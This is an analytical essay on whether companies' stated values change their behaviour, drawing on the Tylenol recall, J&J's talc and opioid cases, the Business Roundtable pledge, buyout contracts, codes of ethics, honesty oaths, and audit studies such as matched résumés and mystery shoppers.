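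The poisonings would have driven away many customers even without a recall, so the recall did not cause all of the loss in market share that accounts of the case often mention. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 7%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Tylenol and the Legacy of J&J's James Burke*. In the company's surveys, 61% of people said they were unlikely to buy the Extra-Strength capsules again, so many of the recalled bottles might never have sold. Compared with leaving the capsules on the shelves, the recall therefore probably cost less than $100 million.

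Monday is the most informative day, because Burke favoured a recall that two federal agencies opposed, and their opposition gave the company an excellent excuse to do less. However, the account of that day is largely Burke's own, given while the company was trying to win customers back. By Tuesday there had been a second apparent poisoning, a regulator supported a recall and the press was watching, so the company would probably have recalled the product whatever its values.

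The company also had commercial reasons to act. Before the poisonings, fewer than 1% of consumers knew that Johnson & Johnson owned Tylenol. Afterwards more than 47% did, and Burke worried about how to protect the company's name. Alan Hilburg, a public relations adviser to the company, later recalled concluding that the public would judge it by its response, not by the cause of the problem, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). Many outside marketing experts doubted that Tylenol could fully recover, but one senior executive told Moore that it would still lead the market even if it won back only half its customers. Sales rebounded within a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With Tylenol recall 2010, a corporate icon stumbles* (2010).

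The journalist Gardiner Harris disputes the heroic version altogether in the 2025 book *No More Tears*. According to a favourable review in The New Republic, *A Devastating New Exposé of Johnson & Johnson Indicts an Entire System*, Harris argues that Johnson & Johnson hid evidence that weaknesses in its distribution system led to the poisonings, and cites a whistleblower who said the company knew the killer worked for a contractor. The whistleblower's allegation is unproven, but if Harris is right, even a company without the stated value would have had reasons to get the bottles back and look generous.

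### Talc and opioids

While the recall was building Johnson & Johnson's reputation for candour, the company was selling baby powder made from talc, a mineral that often occurs near asbestos, which causes cancer. Moore wrote in 1982 that the company "bitterly recalled" a press report from nine years earlier that some baby powder contained asbestos. Moore called the report misleading.

For the Reuters investigation *Johnson & Johnson knew for decades that asbestos lurked in its Baby Powder*, Girion (2018) examined internal documents disclosed in lawsuits. Most of Johnson & Johnson's asbestos tests found none, but from at least 1971 to the early 2000s some found small amounts. In 1976 the company assured the FDA that tests had detected no asbestos "in any sample" of talc produced between December 1972 and October 1973. It did not mention that three laboratories had found asbestos in its talc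 between 1972 and 1975. A New Jersey judge later called this "a form of a misrepresentation by omission". The company denies withholding any relevant test. It says some results concerned industrial talc and others involved minerals that were not asbestos.

In 1973 Johnson & Johnson's research director warned that no powder could be entirely free of particles small enough to inhale, and wrote that a cornstarch version "is obviously another answer". The company began selling one in 1980 but kept the talc version on sale in the United States until 2020 and elsewhere until 2023. Dropping talc would have lost the company little revenue, at least by the end. Talc products brought in $420 million in 2017, about half of one percent of its sales. But a 2003 internal email called the powder a "sacred cow", because the company's caring image depended on it. An auditor who looked only at revenue would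 have badly underestimated what managers thought they would lose.

The litigation has not established whether the powder harmed people. Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026) reports that a California jury awarded $966 million to one user's family in October 2025. In July 2026 a federal court ordered the remaining plaintiffs to show why it should not dismiss their claims, after they withdrew expert witnesses in two test cases. Days later Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced a proposed $5.5 billion settlement of about 76,000 ovarian cancer claims, but maintained that its talc is safe and has never caused cancer.

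Managers' beliefs at the time matter more to a test of the Credo than who wins in court. If they believed the powder was safe, keeping it on sale did not conflict with putting customers first. This defence is weaker for the tests that the company left out of its assurances to the FDA, since a company that puts its users first has reason to let a regulator judge unwelcome results. A confidential memo from 1975 is also hard to reconcile with the Credo. It described a policy of starting safety studies "only as dictated by confrontation", which reduced the risk of producing embarrassing data.

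The evidence on opioid painkillers is thinner. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge found that the company's marketing had overstated the drugs' benefits and played down their risks (Pain News Network, *Oklahoma Supreme Court Reverses Landmark Opioid Ruling*). The company replied that its claims had scientific support and that its products were a tiny fraction of the opioids sold in the state. Insurance Journal's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Tosses $465 Million Opioid Ruling Against J&J* (2021) reports that the state's highest court overturned the judgment five to one, ruling that public nuisance law did not cover the marketing of prescription drugs. The decision removed the company's liability but did not establish that its marketing had been honest.

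The recall is decent evidence that in 1982 the company's top managers would accept a loss of tens of millions of dollars when people were known to have died and the case was national news. It gives us little evidence of what another division would do about a disputed, slow-acting risk that outsiders could not see.

### Objections to relying on costly decisions

Many apparent sacrifices are investments in reputation, which insincere companies will make too, so they are weaker evidence of sincerity. Suppose that, given the publicity in 1982, half of all companies without the value would have recalled the capsules, instead of the 10% in the table. The recall would then raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to only 55%. Auditors can partly address this problem by looking for sacrifices that managers did not expect outsiders to notice, such as dropping a product before announcing it. These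 can't improve a company's reputation much, but finding them usually requires internal records.

A company can profit from a value and still hold it sincerely, so profit should not count against its sincerity. Johnson & Johnson, for example, describes its Credo as "a recipe for business success". But if nearly every company would have made the same profitable choice, an outsider learns almost nothing from it and should record the value as untested.

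Large conflicts are also rare. A company may go decades without anything like the Tylenol poisonings, and a test of its concern for customers reveals little about how it treats its staff. Smaller conflicts are much more common, and several together can be strong evidence. Suppose 60% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones would pay a particular refund they could avoid. One such refund raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 60%, but five independent decisions like it would raise it to 88%. The auditor has to choose which decisions to examine before knowing how they turned out, so that the company can't supply only its five best.

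The last objection is that a good deed can make a later bad one more likely, an effect psychologists call *moral licensing*. In experiments that Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001, people who had first had a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. A 2015 meta-analysis by Irene Blanken and colleagues, covering 91 studies, found a small to medium effect on average, but the effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, so the true figure may be lower. Most of these studies tested individuals over a short period, so the results may not apply to corporations over decades. A 2013 study of 49 large American companies, by Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong, found that those with better records of social responsibility went on to behave more irresponsibly. A correlation in so small a sample can't establish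 that the good deeds were the cause.

Licensing cannot explain why Johnson & Johnson left out the talc tests in 1976, because the recall came six years later, but it might have played some part after that. Harris, quoted in Open's *Books that expose a trusted healthcare brand*, writes that Tylenol and baby powder helped to sustain unusually strong beliefs among employees that the company was "uniquely ethical". Staff who believe that may be slower to suspect a problem in their own division. An auditor who finds one admirable sacrifice should therefore still examine later decisions, including those in parts of the company not involved in it.

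## Comparing organisations that state a value with those that do not

A single costly decision by one company can't show whether stating a value usually makes a difference, so researchers compare many organisations that have stated a value with similar ones that haven't. Companies choose which values to state, so any difference between the two groups may have existed before the statement. Most of these comparisons have found that statements do little by themselves, but some of the exceptions suggest when a statement is likely to matter.

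### Lists of values

*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2015) examined the websites of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In 2011, 85% of them listed values. About 80% mentioned innovation or something close to it, and 70% mentioned integrity. Companies that advertised integrity were no more profitable than the rest and faced class-action lawsuits about as often, but their customers were more satisfied.

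Profit is an odd test of integrity, since a company that turns down dishonest business may well earn less. The three economists ran a more direct test in an early draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011). They obtained employee surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers, and matched them to 197 companies in the index. Companies that advertised a value scored no higher on it with their employees than companies that didn't. Managers' answers were just as unrelated to the values on the company's website, even though managers are supposed to pass those values on to everyone else.

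The survey covered only companies that had applied for a place in the ranking, so it probably missed the worst employers, and their absence makes a correlation harder to find. The values on the websites did have some relation to what companies did, because companies that spent more on research were more likely to advertise innovation. A company may also practise a value but leave it off its website because customers wouldn't care about it.

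Employees' opinions of their managers' integrity did predict company results. The later paper used surveys of about 410,000 employees at 679 companies, and measured integrity by whether staff agreed that "Management's actions match its words" and that managers were honest and ethical. Among the listed companies, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a ratio of market value to assets 0.19 standard deviations higher. Contented staff might praise everything about their employer, but the link remained after the economists adjusted for answers on unrelated matters such as physical safety. However, a company's success may also make its managers look honest, which would produce the same link.

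In 2020 Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull made a similar comparison using employee reviews from the website Glassdoor. Their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, covers 444 large organisations and nine common values. They gave a stated value more weight if the company listed few others. Innovation counted for 25% at the broker Charles Schwab, which lists four values, and 5% at the lender Quicken Loans, which lists 19. For each value, they ranked companies within each industry by weight and compared the ranking with how positively reviewers wrote about that value.

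The article slightly overstates its result when it reports no correlation between the two. According to its notes, the correlations for agility, innovation and respect were positive and statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but they were tiny. With 444 companies, a correlation of about 0.12 is enough to pass the strictest threshold in those notes, and it would account for only 1.5% of the variation between companies. Reviewers may also judge a company more harshly on respect if it constantly talks about respect, which would hide a real improvement.

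*Evaluating espoused values* (Jonsen, Galunic and colleagues, 2015) is more favourable to listing values, though it measured financial performance, not conduct. The study followed the websites of Fortune 100 companies from 2005 to 2008. Galunic explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Does Articulating Your Corporate Values Matter?* that companies did better if their values differed from those of their industry, if they revised them over time, or if they listed a few more than other companies did. He interprets this as a sign that these companies were working harder to understand their own culture. But good performance may also have led to the revisions, because a prosperous company can more easily afford them.

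### The Business Roundtable's pledge

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation*. Since 1997 it had held that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. The 181 chief executives who signed the new statement committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well.

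Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *Was the Business Roundtable Statement on Corporate Purpose Mostly for Show?*, examined whether boards had approved the decision to sign the statement. Of the 48 companies that replied to their enquiry, only one said it had consulted its board first, according to Board Agenda's *US stakeholderism study finds evidence in short supply* (2020). Boards normally decide on major changes of direction, so the chief executives probably didn't expect to make one. In the terms Downs and colleagues used for treaties, the pledge had little depth when the companies signed it. The lack of consultation doesn't show how the companies treated their staff, because a chief executive who believed the company already served everyone would also have seen nothing for the board to decide.

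Bebchuk and Tallarita later reviewed more than 600 documents from companies that had signed the statement. When shareholders proposed steps to put it into practice, most companies replied that the statement required no changes, and none accepted that it required any. The pair concluded that the statement "did not represent a meaningful commitment", as Board Agenda's *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement mostly for show says study* (2021) reports.

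Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, examined how the companies behaved. They compared 141 signatories with nearly 4,000 other listed companies in 2018, the year before the statement, and 2020, the year after. Signatories are unusually large, so the researchers weighted the other companies until the two groups matched in market value, profitability, debt and several other characteristics. Leaving out the control variables, their main equation is

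violation = a + b × signed + c × (signed × after)

Here "signed" is 1 for signatories, "after" is 1 for 2020, and both are 0 otherwise. The coefficient b is the gap between signatories and other companies before the statement, and c is the change in that gap afterwards. If signatories already behaved better, b should be negative, and if the statement improved their behaviour, c should be negative.

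b was positive, and c was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Signatories were 21 percentage points more likely than non-signatories to have broken a federal rule and paid a penalty for it. They also spent more than four times as much on lobbying.

The gap may be misleading, because a violation enters the database only if an agency finds it and imposes a penalty of more than $5,000. A company that attracts more inspectors will therefore have more violations on record. Signatories were no more likely than their peers to pay large settlements over wages or discrimination. The lack of change after signing is better evidence, since whatever drew inspectors to these companies in 2018 was probably still there in 2020. The pandemic made 2020 unusual, but the researchers also found no change when they compared 2017 and 2018 with 2020 and 2021.

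Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, studied the same pledge and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

| Measure | Signatories compared with other companies | Change after signing | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded violation | 21 percentage points more likely | None detected | Raghunandan and Rajgopal |
| Carbon emissions per dollar of revenue | Higher | None detected | Raghunandan and Rajgopal |
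| Rating for treatment of employees | 12.5 points higher out of 100 | Rose faster, but the result is fragile | Dammann and Lawrence |
| Rating for treatment of communities | 6.7 points higher out of 100 | Rose faster | Dammann and Lawrence |
| Leaving Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 | 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely | Does not apply | Dammann and Lawrence |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. The ratings in the table are ESG scores, which commercial agencies give companies for their environmental, social and governance performance. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher ESG scores, but their earlier work had found that these scores correlate with how much a company discloses, and not with its emissions or record of violations. Companies that sign public statements probably also disclose more, which could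 explain their higher scores.

Leaving Russia is closer to a real decision with a cost. Dammann and Lawrence adjusted for size and debt, and in some versions of the analysis for industry, but not for whether a company had any business in Russia to leave. Many of the more than 4,000 companies must have had none. International companies may have been more likely both to sign the statement and to have Russian operations, which could produce a difference this small.

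In their main argument, Dammann and Lawrence treat signing the pledge as a costly signal, because a chief executive who doesn't share its values runs a greater risk of public embarrassment later. If so, a signature could predict conduct even if the pledge changed nothing. That may be enough for an investor choosing shares, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether the value alters decisions.

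Executives' statements under questioning may be more informative. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite work by Chava, Du and Malakar, who found that companies that discussed environmental topics on calls with investors later released smaller amounts of toxic material. Executives on these calls often answer analysts' questions, which gives them less room to make the company look better than it is than a prepared statement would.

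### What directors bargained for in buyouts

Directors often say they would like to do more for employees but that the law obliges them to put shareholders first. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021) studied a setting where the law did not impose this obligation.

In a private-equity buyout, an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aims to sell it later at a profit. The shareholders leave with cash, but the employees stay, and the new owner may cut jobs to help repay the debt. Because the buyer needs the directors' cooperation, the directors can bargain before the sale for a higher price, benefits for the company's executives, or limits on layoffs.

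More than thirty American states have *constituency statutes*, laws that allow directors to consider employees, suppliers and communities when they negotiate a sale. Most date from the wave of hostile takeovers in the 1980s. Bebchuk and colleagues examined the contracts from more than a hundred buyouts over two decades at companies covered by these statutes, to see what the directors had obtained and for whom.

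The directors obtained gains for shareholders, executives and themselves. But in 95% of cases they negotiated no restriction on the buyer's freedom to fire employees, according to Agenda (2020), a publication for company directors. In the remaining contracts, the protections were mostly cosmetic. ProMarket's *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargained* (2020) explains that the terms gave the people they were meant to protect no right to enforce them. An employee fired in breach of such a promise could not sue. The former shareholders had no reason to sue, and the buyer, which had made the promise, now owned the company.

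This evidence is unusually useful because it doesn't depend on what the directors said about their values. The sales were also conflict cases, since a buyer that concedes something to employees will want to pay less for the shares. But the concession could have been small. In a hypothetical $1 billion sale, the directors might ask for three months' pay for any worker who loses a job within a year. If the buyer dismissed 1,000 people who earn $5,000 a month, this would cost $15 million, or 1.5% of the price. Directors who gave much weight to employees' interests for their own sake should have secured something like this fairly often.

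Some of the missing protections may have innocent explanations. Many employees and suppliers have contracts that give them some protection whoever owns the company, such as severance pay. Bebchuk and colleagues accept this, but point out that supporters of the statutes wanted directors to look after the interests that contracts don't protect. Some buyers may also have had no plans to cut jobs, but they would then have given up little by agreeing to a restriction, and directors would have had little reason not to ask for one.

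Directors may also have feared that shareholders would vote down a lower price. This would explain their behaviour, but it would also mean that they did not protect employees when doing so might have cost shareholders money. Bebchuk and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that directors have little incentive to protect anyone else beyond what benefits shareholders.

The study didn't separate companies that stated concern for their employees from companies that did not, so it can't measure the effect of stating that value. But it does put a rough upper limit on how often the value could have affected layoffs in these sales. Most large American companies publish values, and respect for people is among the most common. If such statements regularly influenced what directors asked for, far more than one contract in twenty should have limited firing.

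The same three researchers repeated the exercise in *Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* (2023), examining acquisitions of public companies for more than $1 billion between April 2020 and November 2021. These deals came after the Roundtable's pledge and during a pandemic that had made many workers' insecurity obvious. Directors again bargained for shareholders and executives and obtained little for employees.

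### Diversity pledges after the politics changed

Many American companies made diversity pledges after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, when public pressure to do so was strong. Keeping such a pledge suddenly became harder in 2025. In *Diversity Washing* (2024), Andrew Baker and colleagues found that some companies talked about diversity far more than the make-up of their workforce would suggest. These companies had better ESG scores than others, but were also more likely to incur penalties for discrimination.

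In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order requiring federal contractors to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes and directing agencies to look for large companies to investigate. That week the retailer Target announced that it would end its diversity goals. Its competitor Costco kept its programme. Costco's board had urged shareholders to reject a proposal for a report on the programme's risks, and more than 98% of the votes were cast against it.

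Keeping a diversity pledge may have been riskier for Target than for Costco, since Target had already been through a damaging consumer backlash in 2023 over its Pride merchandise. Their different decisions therefore don't show that Costco meant its pledge and Target didn't. Target's pledge may also have mattered before the company dropped it in 2025. Target could have hired differently for four years because of its goals, and stopped when they became too risky. Other companies may have removed the word "diversity" from their websites and carried on as before, which is the reverse of the usual decoupling. Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing hiring and promotion records from before 2020, from the years of the pledges and from after January 2025, but not by counting deleted web pages.

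### Promises to self-regulate

Chemical companies provide a longer record. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept its principles and codes on pollution and safety, but in the early years the association had no explicit penalties for members that ignored them.

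In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the federal register of toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Companies with worse pollution records were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Selection doesn't easily explain the slower improvement, because dirtier companies usually have more cheap ways to clean up. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without sanctions, since a member can share the industry's improved reputation without reducing its own pollution.

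Later research on Responsible Care found mixed results. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that taking part had raised the toxicity of plants' pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. In a separate paper the same year, they found that it had reduced industrial accidents. One possible explanation is that the programme helped members do what already served their interests, since accidents are expensive for a plant's owner and hard to hide, while neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions.

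In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They studied American industrial sites under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to policing themselves. Those that had made this commitment were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of compliance.

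Surveillance helped and threats did not. A threat gives insincere companies a reason to promise too, whereas inspections after the promise make it harder to neglect. The result for sites with poor records is discouraging, because those are the sites where a regulator would most like promises to work. Since regulators choose which sites to watch, the study can't fully separate the effect of their attention from their reasons for watching. Still, Short and Toffel found that whether anyone was checking was a better guide to a site's later conduct than the promise was.

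### Codes of ethics and their enforcement

Research on corporate codes of ethics has produced seemingly contradictory results. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008). About 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could do harm.

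Kaptein and Schwartz blamed much of the conflict on differences in how the studies defined codes and what they measured. Some researchers asked managers whether they thought their code worked, while others looked for misconduct. Managers may well approve of a code that has no effect on what staff do. A tally of this kind also counts a small, careless study as much as a large, careful one.

A meta-analysis, which pools results and gives larger samples more weight, avoids that last problem. Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño published one in 2010, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, drawing on more than thirty years of research into unethical decisions at work. They treated having a code and enforcing it as separate factors. Once they allowed for other features of the organisation, having a code made no detectable difference to unethical choices, while enforcing it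 made a substantial difference.

The estimate for enforcement may be too high. In many of the underlying studies, the same people described both their employer and their own behaviour or intentions in questionnaires. Someone who cheats may say that nobody enforces the rules partly as an excuse. Organisations that enforce their rules also tend to be well managed in other ways, which is hard to adjust for completely. Even so, the result fits what Short and Toffel found using regulators' records instead of questionnaires.

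A written code still has some use, because a company can hardly enforce a rule it has never set down. But an outsider can learn more from a company's disciplinary record than from its code, especially if the company has punished someone senior while they were bringing in a lot of money.

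## Experiments on ethics codes and value statements

Choosing at random who sees a code of ethics avoids the selection problem that weakens comparisons between companies. The two groups should be alike on average, so if they behave differently, the code is probably the reason.

Outsiders can't assign values to companies at random, but they can control the situations they present to a company that has declared a value. If an employer says it treats all applicants fairly, a researcher can send it applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race. This tests whether the employer acts on the value, but not whether it would have behaved worse if it had never declared it.

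### Reading a code before deciding

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

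Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, most drawn from dilemmas that developers had posted online. Each scenario offered two actions and an "unsure" option. In one, a developer with unfinished work could copy data to a personal hard drive and take it home, or stay late. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have copied the data, compared with six of the 56 who had not. In another, 21 of the 49 and 21 of the 56 were willing to write software that evades a test, as Volkswagen had done to pass emissions inspections. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in any scenario, among either students or professionals.

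Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a critique of AI guidelines, overstates the main finding when it reports that the effectiveness of codes "is almost zero". The control group had also read that the company was ethical, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line value statement rather than with no statement at all. The sample was also small, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, against 50% of the others, and even that gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the three researchers, was more careful when he told NC State (2018) that they "were unable to find any effect".

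People risk nothing by choosing the honest option in a scenario, so they probably behave worse at work than they say they would. If a code doesn't improve even their answers, it seems unlikely to improve their behaviour. But a code can't improve answers much when nearly everyone already chooses the honest option, as in the hard drive scenario. A questionnaire also doesn't test one of a code's main uses, giving a developer something to point to when refusing a manager's order.

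Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them would have written the test-evading software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that infamous cases may influence developers where a code of ethics does not. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may be more careful anyway.

Reading a code once is also a weak treatment compared with years of training and discipline. *Field Evidence on the Impact of Anti-Bribery Policies on Employee Knowledge* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at an international technology company that has the same weakness but used real employees and a real policy. The researchers randomly gave 1,235 employees a 19-page anti-bribery policy in legal language, a four-page version, a one-page infographic or nothing. None of the versions improved employees' knowledge of the rules or reduced corrupt behaviour. The knowledge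 test may have been too easy to guess. In one question, reproduced by the compliance blog Radical Compliance, employees had to pick which of four situations does not raise a red flag, and a sensible person might manage that without reading any policy. Existing staff had probably also seen the rules before, so the control group wasn't really untreated.

Codes have worked better in experiments when someone certified or signed them. *Can a Code of Ethics Improve Manager Behavior and Investor Confidence?* (Davidson and Stevens, 2013) used a laboratory game in which an "investor" decides how much money to give a "manager". The money triples, and the manager decides how much, if any, to return. Showing managers a code did not make them return more. Investors expected better treatment because of the code, didn't get it, and trusted managers less as the game went on. Managers returned more only when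 they could certify that they would follow the code and the investor could see whether they had certified. A signature from senior leaders may also help. In the scenario experiment *Effective, but not all the time*, a code signed by the executive board improved people's stated intentions, while a positive or negative tone made no difference.

*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2021) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 hired workers, in which 24% more of them shirked when the researchers introduced corporate social responsibility into the job. The researchers attribute this to moral licensing, which would mean that an organisation's good deeds can make its staff feel freer to behave badly.

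AI coding agents allow a much cleaner experiment because they read written instructions before they start work. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) examined 40,079 instruction files from 8,893 software projects and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of the files. It did not test whether agents acted on those statements. A researcher could do so by running the same agent on the same task hundreds of times, with and without a particular statement. This would come about as close as possible to observing both D(V=1) and D(V=0), at least for decisions that a company leaves to its agents.

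### Reminders and oaths

If people forget their values under temptation, a well-timed reminder might reduce cheating. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported an experiment in which students could earn money by exaggerating how many number puzzles they had solved. Students who had first listed books they read at school claimed to have solved 4.22 puzzles on average, while those who had tried to list the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories. In the main analysis of 4,674 participants, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles than the others, a difference well within the range of chance.

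A 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom, and governments spent time and effort putting the idea into practice. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, found no effect in six studies with 5,794 participants. Their team included all five original researchers. The research blog Data Colada later published evidence that someone had fabricated data in the 2012 paper's field experiment, and the journal retracted that paper. Kristal and colleagues stress that they tested only where people sign, and that their result doesn't count against oaths or honour codes in general.

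The evidence for honesty oaths is stronger. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths against no oath in an online game where 21,506 British and American participants could gain by evading tax. Ten oaths raised compliance by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) advises companies to name the specific behaviour they want and to place the oath close to the decision, but most corporate value statements do neither.

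Since 2015, Dutch law has required every bank employee to swear or promise, among other things, to "make the customer's interests central". Researchers found that two thirds of the financial staff who swore an oath did not feel bound by it, according to DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016).

Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent trained mystery customers to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each customer had €12,000 in savings and asked about a loan to buy an €8,000 car. Paying from savings would have left €4,000, slightly more than the €3,800 reserve that the national household-finance institute recommended, so the customer did not need to borrow. But the bank would earn more from a loan.

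| What the customer mentioned first | Branches visited | Branches that mainly recommended the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 | 31 (46%) |
| Whether the bank protects customers' interests | 67 | 24 (36%) |
| The banker's oath | 67 | 20 (30%) |

Only the question about the oath had a statistically significant effect. Weitzel and Kirchler suggest that this question brings to mind more than customers' interests, but the results for the two kinds of reminder differed by four branches, which is too few to show that one worked better than the other. Advisers may also have suspected that a customer who asked about the oath knew how to complain, since bankers can face disciplinary action for breaking it.

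All the advisers worked under the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of a reminder, not the effect of the oath itself. Five years after the law took effect, nearly half of advisers recommended the product that suited the bank despite the oath. Training may not change this either. Weitzel and Kirchler cite an earlier test at a Dutch bank in which an ethics course had no effect on the advice given in a similar scenario.

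### Matched résumés

In *Whitened résumés* (2016), Sonia Kang and colleagues tested employers that say they value diversity. Some Black and Asian applicants "whiten" their résumés by using a more typically white first name or leaving out work with ethnic organisations. The researchers wrote résumés with equivalent qualifications, whitened some of them, and sent one to each of 1,600 entry-level job openings in 16 American metropolitan areas. They then recorded which applicants were invited to interview.

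Black applicants heard back from 10% of employers when they left their résumés unchanged and from 25.5% when they whitened both the name and the experience, that is, removed or played down racial cues. For Asian applicants, the figures were 11.5% and 21%. Employers whose advertisements expressed support for diversity discriminated no less than the others.

The method needs no cooperation from the employer. A recruiter who believes the applicant is real makes an ordinary hiring decision and has no reason to act differently for researchers. An auditor who interviewed the same recruiter would mostly learn the recruiter's espoused theory. The researchers wrote the résumés, so they know the qualifications are equivalent, and they chose at random which version each employer received. A large difference in replies therefore has to come from how employers reacted to the signs of race, whatever recruiters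 believe about their own motives.

The comparison between the two kinds of employer is less reliable. Employers chose whether to mention diversity, and some may have done so because they had a record of discrimination to repair. The sample was also small enough that diversity statements could have reduced discrimination by a few percentage points without the study detecting it. If the résumés were split evenly, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups of employers would be roughly ten points. The average gap between whitened and unwhitened résumés was 12.5 points.

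The statements did influence applicants. In another part of the research, people from minorities whitened their résumés less when applying to an employer that presented itself as valuing diversity. Those employers were no fairer, so the statement could hurt applicants by encouraging them to reveal details that employers would hold against them.

Sending one résumé to each employer can't show whether a particular company discriminates. If a company replied to 20% of white applicants and 10% of equally qualified Black ones, a researcher would need about 400 applications to have a good chance of detecting the gap, which is feasible only for large employers. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 companies. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black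 applicants lost to discrimination, so an industry average can considerably overstate discrimination at many of its companies.

### Complaints, customers and forbidden requests

The same approach works for any stated value that implies how an organisation should respond to a stranger. Suppose a manufacturer promises to investigate every safety complaint, whoever sends it. A tester could send the same complaint many times, choosing at random whether it comes from a large customer or an unknown individual, and compare how often each receives a proper reply. The tester must decide beforehand what counts as a proper reply, because otherwise any polite email might be counted as one.

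A tester can check a policy that requires staff to refuse something by asking for it. For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients, asking for an anonymous company. International standards require such firms to check a client's identity, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification. Reminding the firms of the rules made them no more likely to comply, and offering extra money to get round them made the firms much less likely to comply.

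The same design could test a company's own promises as well as it tested an international standard. For example, a fictitious customer could ask an AI company's sales staff to allow a use that its policy prohibits, and offer contracts of different sizes. Varying the money turns the request into a conflict case and lets the tester estimate how much it would take for the company to abandon the value. Asking the company's chatbot for the same thing would test the product rather than the organisation, and the chatbot may refuse requests that the sales team would welcome.

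### Ethical and legal limits

Staged tests deceive people who never agreed to take part, and use up their time. Weitzel and Kirchler argue that a review board can accept this if the likely benefits outweigh the harms, and the University of Innsbruck's board approved their study. Conversations with advisers averaged about ten minutes, and Weitzel and Kirchler did not name the banks. A tester who sends fake applications should decline any interview promptly to avoid taking a place from a real applicant.

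Some tests could do far more damage. A false report of misconduct may start an investigation into an innocent employee, and a fake safety complaint may divert engineers from a real one. If a test involves a request that staff must refuse, the tester needs to stop it before anyone supplies a weapon, releases private data or commits a crime. This is easier for a company testing itself than for an outsider, because a senior manager can authorise the test and step in.

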